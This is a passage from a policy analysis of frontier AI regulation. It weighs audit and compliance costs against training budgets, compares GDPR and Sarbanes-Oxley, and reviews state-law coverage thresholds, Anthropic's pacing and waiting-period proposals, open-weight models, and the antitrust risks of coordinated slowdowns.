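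The investment that Anthropic plans alongside Accenture is at least $200 million a year, ten times the hypothetical cost. That is not the price of auditing one developer, and both companies benefit from announcing a large number. But if governments came to expect every developer to spend as much, it would take 40% of revenue at a company with annual sales of $500 million, and about 0.6% at Anthropic, based on its revenue pace in the first half of 2026.

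Estimates for other kinds of AI rules are less useful. Germany's statistical office put the cost of compliance for a high-risk AI system under the EU's law at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. "High-risk" there refers to uses such as hiring and medical devices, so most of these systems are very different from a frontier model.

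The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the think tank that opposed a ban on superintelligence, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its paper *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow two existing rules. The chatbots predicted much higher costs than the official figures. AEI (2025) used the same method to estimate that AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions about people, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence that the official figures are wrong, and even the highest estimate for AB 1018 is only $600,000 a year.

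American states have barely begun to impose audit costs on frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explained that the new Illinois law requires independent audits, but California's and New York's laws do not. Large developers in New York and Illinois must also pay assessments that fund the regulators' work. A state could make these assessments burden large and small developers equally by scaling them to revenue. Audit fees are harder to scale this way because they depend on the work involved.

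### How much it costs to reach the frontier

The cost of building frontier models is already a far larger barrier than any of the compliance costs estimated above. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts data from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. In an older forecast, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027, which would make them too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations.

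Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent far less. Their figures come from documents they published before selling shares in Hong Kong, and Anthropic's come from its filing for a share sale. Such documents are more reliable than a company's publicity because investors can sue over false statements. The table compares three possible annual costs with each company's spending: the rough pay of six embedded evaluators ($3 million), the invented cost ($20 million), and the yearly share of Anthropic's planned investment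 ($200 million).

| Developer and period | Computing for research and training, per year | $3 million | $20 million | $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, doubled | At least $11.9 billion | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.06% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 1.4% | 9% | 93% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 2.1% | 14% | 142% |

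A company spending billions of dollars a year would hardly notice the two lower costs. They also become a smaller share of spending as it grows. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and $20 million would have been almost 5% of that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $20 million is about 0.05% of a year's spending.

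*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) drew a similar conclusion about another rule, which would require developers to argue in writing that a model is safe enough. Because frontier development is so expensive, the rule would probably apply to only a few companies, and they could bear the cost.

The fixed-cost argument is stronger for developers that try to catch up cheaply. Denain and Wu pointed out that a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. Z.ai's later models have come within six or seven months of the American frontier by Epoch AI's estimate, although its spending has probably risen since mid-2025. An American company following the same strategy on $200 million a year could afford $3 million for evaluators, but $20 million would take a tenth of its computing budget, and $200 million would put it out of business. So whether audits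 hurt competition depends partly on whether regulators ask for a six-person effort like METR's or something on the scale of Anthropic's plan with Accenture.

Two of the critics' examples do not support the argument well. Townhall named Meta as the competitor most exposed to the rules, but also reported that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the year before. Even $200 million is about 0.3% of that. Meta might lose from a rule that restricted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it could afford an audit. The Dossier's seven engineers would pay nothing under California's and New York's laws, because neither applies to small developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

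### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data. Large technology companies already dominated many of the markets it affected, so economists watched to see whether the law would strengthen those companies.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, video and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made their visits appear to come from a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

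One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration, a measure of how much a few companies dominate a market, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase. In advertising, which regulators scrutinized most, vendor use fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25%.

By the end of 2018, the overall changes had disappeared. Only advertising still showed an effect, with vendor use 6% lower and concentration 6% higher than before the law. Supporters of regulation have two reasons to be cautious about this apparent good news. Vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, so it might have ended the year higher without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no suitable group of unaffected websites to test this. Enforcement was also weak, with no fines in this market until the end of 2020, so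 the small vendors may have recovered because websites stopped worrying about the law.

The study did not measure the vendors' compliance costs. Websites chose to drop small vendors, perhaps because they trusted Google to offer a better product or to follow the law. Something similar could happen in AI even if audits cost companies nothing. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one from a company with embedded evaluators, even if a start-up's model were just as safe. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on this kind of pressure, but the pressure would also favour whichever companies the evaluators reached first.

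Johnson and colleagues cite work by Jia and others, who found that venture capital investment in European technology companies was lower after the GDPR. They also cite a paper by Janssen and others that linked the law to mobile apps leaving the market. An app can cost very little to make, so even a modest legal bill may exceed what it earns. Fixed costs do the most harm to products this cheap to make, and a frontier model is close to the opposite case.

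The web market also had many vendors, and a website could replace one by changing some code. Frontier AI has about five leading developers, and the cost of computing keeps most newcomers out whatever the rules are. Even if a rule was unlikely to drive out one of those five, the loss would matter much more than losing a tenth of web vendors, which would still leave customers with plenty of choice.

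### Audits of listed companies after Enron

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, is a closer parallel because it makes companies pay for outside checks. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* explains that Section 404 requires every listed company to assess its own controls over financial reporting, and that larger companies must also have an independent auditor examine them.

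An early report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, found that small companies paid far more in audit fees relative to revenue than large ones. Companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth more than $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

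At those rates, a company with revenue of $50 million would pay $570,000 and one with revenue of $5 billion would pay $6.5 million. The larger company has 100 times the revenue but pays only about 11 times as much. AI audit fees would probably also rise more slowly than revenue, but they would still rise, because a company with more models and more staff gives its auditors more to examine. If so, the calculation with a fixed $20 million exaggerates the gap.

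Part of the gap must predate the act, since listed companies already paid for audits. But the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found at the time that the higher costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market. A company can escape the rule by going private and still keep its business. A frontier developer could not so easily escape a law that covered every company above a certain size or capability, although it might move abroad or stay just below the limit.

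Later evidence is more favourable to the audits. In 2010, Congress exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the independent audit of their controls and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study companies worth between $75 million and $250 million. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the SEC's staff found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting these companies would justify the loss of protection for investors. The SEC enforces the act and might be expected to defend it, so its staff were not neutral.

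GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) returned to the question nearly 20 years later and found that large companies paid more in total but small ones bore a heavier burden. Exemptions had saved small companies money. The report also cited research suggesting that companies with less reliable accounts tend to be smaller, so the companies least able to afford an audit may need it most. If the same is true of AI, excusing a small developer with a very capable model from audits could save it money but leave the public with the greatest risk.

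Critics of the act often blame it for the falling number of companies that sell shares to the public. Caroline Crenshaw, then a Democratic member of the SEC, disputed this in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *New SEC Leadership Will Likely Exempt More Companies from Section 404(b)* (2025) quotes her as saying that the number had been declining for decades, and that the remaining listed companies accounted for about twice as large a share of the American economy as in the 1990s. Her figures show that large listed companies have prospered under the rules, but they offer little evidence about companies that never went public. Fewer and larger firms are also what we would expect if fixed compliance costs favor large companies.

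Like the pacing proposals, Sarbanes–Oxley uses paid outside auditors and places lighter requirements on small firms. But the companies it hurt most were worth less than $75 million, and a company of that size could not pay for a single frontier training run.

### Compliance costs by size of firm

Economists who measure the cost of regulation as a whole have found that the smallest firms do not bear the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses detailed data on jobs at American workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill went to work on complying with government rules. The average share between 2002 and 2014 was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on the definition of that work. The total for 2014 was $239 billion, or $289 billion including the equipment those employees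 used.

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance first rises with firm size and then falls, whereas it would fall steadily if all compliance costs were fixed. In the version of the study that Trebbi and Zhang published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, the share peaks at around 500 employees. At that size, it is 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest. The smallest firms' share is therefore about 20% lower than the largest firms'.

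One likely reason is that many American rules exempt small firms or require less of them. Above the size where the exemptions end, the burden falls as firms grow, as fixed costs would produce. The results therefore support the claim that regulation puts medium-sized firms at a disadvantage against the largest ones, but they contradict the broader claim that it always hurts the smallest firms most.

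The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and compliance advisers, on which small firms may rely more. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites industry surveys in which outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But audits by METR or Accenture would also be outside services, and they might make up a much larger share of the cost of a pacing law. The measure also omits firms that never opened because of the rules. If regulation had already deterred the small firms that would have found it most expensive, the measure would understate the burden.

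Its measure of size does not transfer easily to AI either. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee. At the same ratio, a company with 500 employees would have $7 billion in revenue, and $20 million in audit costs would be less than 0.3% of that. AI companies also spend heavily on computers, so a cost that is large relative to their wages may still be a small share of their total budget.

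The pattern may still apply when company size is measured by revenue instead of number of employees. A developer too small to be covered by the rules would pay nothing. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue, the threshold for heavier duties in California and New York, would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.06%, based on its revenue pace in the first half of 2026.

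## Which developers the rules would cover

Whether audits protect incumbents depends on the coverage threshold, which is the level of revenue, computing power or capability above which a rule applies. If a law exempts every challenger, its compliance costs cannot keep challengers out. But this holds only if challengers stay exempt as they grow, and the exemption does not help a company whose product the law forbids.

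### Thresholds in state law and in Anthropic's proposals

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models meet that threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. California and Illinois count affiliates' revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up controlled by Google would exceed the revenue threshold.

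The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 16 minutes.

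New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers there will also have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting on 1 January 2028. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York also requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that audit requirements had been dropped from both earlier laws. Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell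 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A broad reading of "financial interest" might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois audits would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is fair when the task is judging how dangerous a model is, but less so when it is checking whether a developer followed its own published framework.

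None of the three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. Anthropic wants the federal government to go further, and in June 2026 it published its own framework. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and that either have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

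The spending test closes a gap in the state laws. A start-up could raise billions of dollars before it sold anything, then train a very dangerous model while facing only light duties under those laws. But the test would also bring a well-funded rival under the rules before it had any income to pay for compliance. Challengers that spend less, such as Z.ai, would be less likely to reach the threshold.

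| Rule | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audit |
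| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Risk report every six months, outside evaluator, tests that can lead to a blocked release |
| Amodei's November 2026 principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Embedded evaluators, waiting period, limits on capability |

### Baker's case for spreading AI widely

Amodei defended such thresholds most fully in his August 2026 exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. Baker argued that a dangerous technology must either be controlled by a few companies and politicians, because it is too dangerous to spread, or be given to as many people as possible, because it is too dangerous to concentrate. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the dispute, he preferred to spread it because he thought trusting absolute power to be benevolent had rarely ended well.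 Baker had also said Amodei expected that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, but Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so.

Amodei called this a "false choice". He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. In his view, fair institutions can restrain powerful companies without giving their power to someone else. He also said that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow "the very best models while not constraining those who are catching up", and that government testers should examine frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. Both policies would hurt Anthropic's business and help its challengers.

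There is evidence that rules on the best models cost their developers money. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author worked on AI policy in the White House, explains that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Delaying only the leader's release would take away some of its most profitable weeks.

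But Amodei's reply deals better with competition between companies than with Baker's fear of concentrated power. Exempting small developers does not help people who cannot get access to the best models in the meantime. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT 5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval. This supports Baker's worry that a few officials and companies could decide who uses advanced AI. Clear published tests, which Amodei also wants, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

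Baker's alternative of spreading AI widely also has a weakness, which is that it may not protect well against biological attack, even if it guards against tyranny. If everyone can use a model that helps design a pandemic virus, defenders need more than equal access to it. Amodei argued, in a piece published by Anthropic, that such a model might let attackers produce a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence could take years.

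### Companies that outgrow their exemption

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that some provisions of SB 53 apply to every frontier developer, so Amodei was not quite right when he told Baker that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million "from being covered at all". According to the law firm ZwillGen, any company that releases a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report with details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The mistake barely weakens Amodei's argument, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can easily afford to write that report.

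A more serious problem arises when a successful challenger reaches the threshold. With the same hypothetical $20 million compliance cost and 10% profit margin, a developer with revenue just under $500 million makes almost $50 million in profit and pays nothing to comply. If its revenue rises just above $500 million, its profit falls to about $30 million and does not return to $50 million until revenue reaches $700 million.

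How much this matters depends on how fast the company grows. Anthropic's annual revenue pace rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, to $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cited. At that rate, a company would go from $500 million to $700 million in about six weeks. A company growing by 20% a year would take almost two years, and might prefer to delay some sales or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties or helping newly covered developers pay for their first audits.

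The computing threshold will cover more companies over time even if nobody changes it. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be far behind the frontier by then. The revenue threshold will be the main thing keeping their developers exempt, and legislators can change that threshold too.

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and by September it had risen to $500 million. These changes helped small companies, but a later one could hurt them, since California's technology department must recommend every year from January 2027 whether the law's definitions need updating. A separate Illinois bill states that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks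 and need further legislation.

Lowering a threshold can be justified. Anthropic's June framework proposes reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing the computing-power threshold with one based on capability, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing over time. Lowering the revenue threshold without evidence of such danger would look more like protectionism.

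Customers can also demand audits from developers that the law exempts. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois audits and disclosures will change contracts with AI suppliers and the checks that businesses make before buying. A hospital might ask every supplier for an audit because the largest ones already have one. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would then have to choose between paying for an audit and losing the sale. This is still a prediction, since no Illinois audit has taken place, and customers might accept a cheaper, narrower check from a small supplier. A regulator could help by publishing a standard for such checks.

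### What a waiting period does to a lead

Thresholds also determine who has to wait under a slowdown. Suppose two companies each need six months of work to move from one capability level to the next. The leader reaches level 1 in January and the follower reaches it in July. A rule then makes companies wait three months before they start work on level 2.

| Rule | Leader reaches level 2 | Follower reaches level 2 | Lead |
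|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | July | January | 6 months |
| Every developer waits after reaching level 1 | October | April | 6 months |
| Only a model that advances the frontier must wait | October | January | 3 months |

If everyone waits, the leader and the follower each lose three months, and their ranking doesn't change. If the rule applies only to the first company to reach level 1, the follower can start on level 2 at once and halve the gap. After another round, the two companies would be tied. Both versions of the rule delay the frontier from July to October.

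The lead would shrink by less than this, because Amodei's proposed wait would only stop a company from using its new model to improve the next ones. If the new model doubled the speed of research, 90 days of work with the old model would take 45 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait would set the company back 45 days. The leader's advantage would fall from six months to about four and a half. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company would lose about a week each time.

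A challenger might also benefit if the leader could sell its new model during the wait. Unless the law or the leader's terms of use forbade it, the challenger could buy access and use the model for research the leader was not yet allowed to do. This would help competition but defeat part of the wait's purpose.

Amodei's August reply describes a rule that exempts developers behind the frontier, and Anthropic's own wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier. His November proposal for a legal wait is less clear. Diario TI describes it as covering a "much more capable" model from a frontier developer. If that means more capable than the developer's last model, a close rival would have to wait too, and the developers' ranking would stay the same. If it means more capable than any existing model, the rival would not have to wait. A bill would need to specify which meaning applies,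 and Anthropic's position on that choice would be a good test of what Amodei told Baker.

His proposed limits on capability raise the same issue, because a limit that applies equally to everyone can still protect the leader. Suppose the leader may not go beyond a certain level until it has better safeguards, and developing them takes three months. If it publishes its methods, a follower can adopt them when it reaches that level and lose little time. If it keeps them secret, the follower may have to spend three months developing its own.

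Exempting followers has drawbacks for safety. A company six months behind can build today's most dangerous model in six months, so it cannot stay exempt from safety tests just because another company is ahead. A shrinking lead may also tempt the leader to take fewer safety precautions, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Chinese developers would gain on American ones under either version, since an American law would not make them wait. The rules could exempt followers from the waiting period but still require every developer to test a model that might be dangerous.

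### Models that anyone can download

Users of an open-weight model download its trained parameters, or weights. They pay only for computing and do not need the developer's permission to keep using the model. For many start-ups, such a model is the cheapest alternative to buying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A separate dispute over these models arose in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In response, Microsoft organised a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent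 company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

According to the letter, relying only on closed models is not safe either, because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The programmer antirez similarly wrote that the first serious AI incident would probably happen inside a frontier developer while it was testing a new model. The Hugging Face break-in supports his view, since OpenAI's models were still in testing and outsiders learned of the problem late. This is evidence that closed models need more scrutiny, but not that a dangerous open model would be safe.

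Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He did not think that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. But he also wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hurt some of Anthropic's strongest open-weight competitors. Anthropic could therefore still benefit from restrictions, even though he opposed a ban.

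He told Baker that open weights only partly reduce the concentration of power, because people still need chips to run the models. He is right that downloading a model does not make chips less scarce, but a company with its own copy can rent them from any of several suppliers, and no developer can withdraw the model from it. That independence has some value after what happened to Fable's users in June.

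Testing an open-weight model before release is possible, because until then its developer has the only copy. The tests would have to be more demanding than for a closed model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Testers would therefore need to learn what it could do without them. A developer that offers a closed model through its own website can watch for misuse, add protections later or switch the model off.

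The power to block an open model also works only before release. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the release of an unsafe frontier model should be "blocked or reversed". A regulator could order Hugging Face and other hosts to remove the files, but it could not retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded. It therefore has a reason to be more cautious with open models than with closed ones, and their developers might have to wait longer for approval. A waiting period would have to delay publication of the weights too, because anyone could use a model published on the day training finished to build the next one.

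Laws written for closed models can unintentionally cover open ones. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argued that Amodei's June proposals put pressure on open releases by combining compulsory tests with a duty to protect model weights. Read literally, such a duty would forbid developers from publishing their weights. Illinois avoided this by asking large developers how they protect "unreleased" weights, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes. A federal law could do the same.

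Another difficulty is that the rules might cover companies that adapt someone else's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* adds the computing used in the original training run to that used for later changes. A start-up that makes small changes to a very large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, although the wording could be read differently. It would not need an audit unless its revenue passed $500 million, but it might have to publish a transparency report.

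The Context also argued that a frontier developer could absorb the cost of these rules and an open-weight publisher mostly could not. That is true of a small publisher facing an expensive test, but the main issue is that a ban on publishing removes an open-weight publisher's product, whatever the company's size. Meta's revenue, for example, would not help it publish a model that the government had blocked.

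Audit requirements and restrictions on open weights also affect customers differently. Suppose a task costs a business $10 on a closed model and $3 in computing on an open one. If the open model's developer spends $20 million on an audit and still publishes the model, the business still pays $3. If a regulator blocks the model, the business has to pay $10 or find another open model. Closed developers would gain customers immediately, even if no rival went bankrupt. Restricting open weights therefore protects closed developers from competition more than requiring audits does, and regulators should need stronger evidence of danger before imposing such a restriction.

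Such a restriction would also be hard to apply to the models that caused the dispute. The three state laws cover any developer whose models are available in those states, according to Mondaq, but an American attorney general has little power over a company in China that publishes model files online. Amodei acknowledged that testing would need to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. Without China's agreement, a power to block open models would stop American companies from publishing them while Chinese companies continued.

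## When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

No American law yet limits how fast a company may develop AI, so frontier developers that want to slow down together have to agree on a limit among themselves. This is the second step of Amodei's plan. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making such agreements.

### Agreements that are illegal whatever the reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se", because they nearly always harm customers. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will not usually consider why they did it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason",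 weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Suppose two bakeries agree that each will bake no more than 1,000 loaves a day. The agreement is illegal even if they only wanted to reduce waste. If they instead shared a method of testing flour for mould, a court would ask how this affected the price and quality of bread.

A joint slowdown in AI looks more like the limit on loaves. The law firm Holland & Knight said a court could treat it as a limit on output, because the companies would be restricting the amount, quality or pace of what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train models above a certain size before March, their customers would have to wait longer for better models. The firm expected the choice between the two legal tests to decide such a case. A court would view an agreement to fund joint safety research very differently if each company still set its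 own timetable.

Courts sometimes relax the per se rule when a product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that a slowdown run by an independent auditor might support a similar argument. That argument would be hard to win, because companies already build frontier models without cooperating.

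Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company may slow down alone. Anthropic's delay in pretraining and its 14-day wait carry little risk as long as it did not arrange them with a rival. A conditional commitment is riskier because a rival can accept it. For example, Felstead pointed out that OpenAI could keep part of its 2018 charter promise on its own, by no longer competing with another project, but could hardly start assisting that project without the project's consent.

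A slowdown agreement needs clear terms, inspections and consequences for cheating if it is to last, but these features also make it easier to challenge in court. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead noted that all of them help prove that an agreement exists. Embedded evaluators alone do not create this problem, because each company can admit them without consulting its competitors.

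The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and customers can all sue over an illegal slowdown, and customers who win can collect three times their loss. If the slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies could owe $600 million instead of $200 million. A federal administration that supported the slowdown could not remove this risk, because states and customers can sue without its approval.

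### The engineers' safety defence

Safety is the obvious defence for a slowdown, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from submitting competitive bids, so they would not discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

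The trial court did not investigate whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. It cannot accept the argument that competition itself is unreasonable, which the justices called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The decision is a serious obstacle to pacing, because Amodei, like the engineers, argues that competition makes a product dangerous. The engineers lost even under the rule of reason, the more lenient of the two tests, so persuading a court to apply it would not be enough to save a slowdown.

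Felstead suggested that a court might be more lenient toward AI companies that pause after a failed safety test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale. The breadth of the agreement may matter more. The engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complex, and the Court left the society free to seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Pausing one type of model after it fails a test is closer to that narrower rule than a general limit on the pace of AI development would be.

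### Cooperation from safest to riskiest

| Type of cooperation | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Warning rivals about a new way to bypass safeguards | Low, if companies leave out prices and business plans |
| Common test methods | Running the same safety tests on each other's models | Usually low, but higher if the tests reveal a rival's plans |
| Common release standards | Holding back a model until it passes an agreed test | Depends on whether each company stays free to decide |
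| Agreed limits on training or timing | Training nothing above a set level before a set date | Highest, because a court may find the agreement illegal in itself |

Frontier developers already share threat data. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect Chinese competitors copying their models by collecting outputs. Even this sharing can affect competition, because the threat came from rivals. Exchanging signs of copying is fairly easy to defend, but a joint decision to refuse certain customers would be much harder to defend.

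In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggested that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models because they feared regulators. Testing models before release would catch dangers sooner, but it would also show each company how far the other had progressed. An independent tester could examine both companies' models and tell each only whether the other had passed.

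Under a release standard, a model that can exploit software flaws might have to pass alignment tests before it is sold. If each company chooses on its own to follow a published standard, this is ordinary standard-setting. But if the companies promise one another to hold back every model that fails, they have also agreed to limit output.

The four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause carry different antitrust risks too. Felstead saw little risk in voluntary pauses but considerable risk in a contract among developers. The version with a shared auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test would still stop work at the others. The companies would have a better defence if the auditor were independent and had no discretion in applying the tests.

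METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor that passed one company's training dates to the other could become the channel for a secret agreement between them, so keeping METR's Anthropic team separate helps reduce the antitrust risk.

### What existing protections leave open

Competitors that do research together already have some protection from antitrust law. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the DOJ and FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, its members owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, which would be $200 million in the example with 10 million subscribers. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably use it to develop safety tests together.

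The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not cover a joint slowdown. It excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development, except where needed to protect trade secrets, and agreements that restrict what members produce or sell outside the venture. A promise to pause training would fall under the first exclusion, and a promise to delay a release under the second. Exclusion does not make either promise illegal, but it leaves the companies subject to the usual antitrust rules and triple damages.

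The act also protects organisations that write voluntary standards, if they are open, balance different interests, allow appeals and decide by consensus. Companies that take part do not get the same protection, so an AI standards body could owe only actual damages for an illegal standard while Anthropic and Google, as members, owed three times as much.

In April 2014, the FTC and DOJ tried to reassure companies that antitrust law is not a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat data (quoted in Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, 2014). Technical details of an attack are very different from companies' present or future prices and output, according to the summary in Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies also warned companies not to use such exchanges as "a cover" for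 limiting competition (quoted in National Law Review).

The same reasoning applies to a warning about a flaw in an AI model's safeguards, but not necessarily to an agreement about capabilities or release dates. The statement described how the two agencies saw the law but created no legal protection, so customers and states could still sue. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting companies that exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. A warning about AI agents that break into other companies' computers might qualify, but a promise to stop training those agents almost certainly would not.

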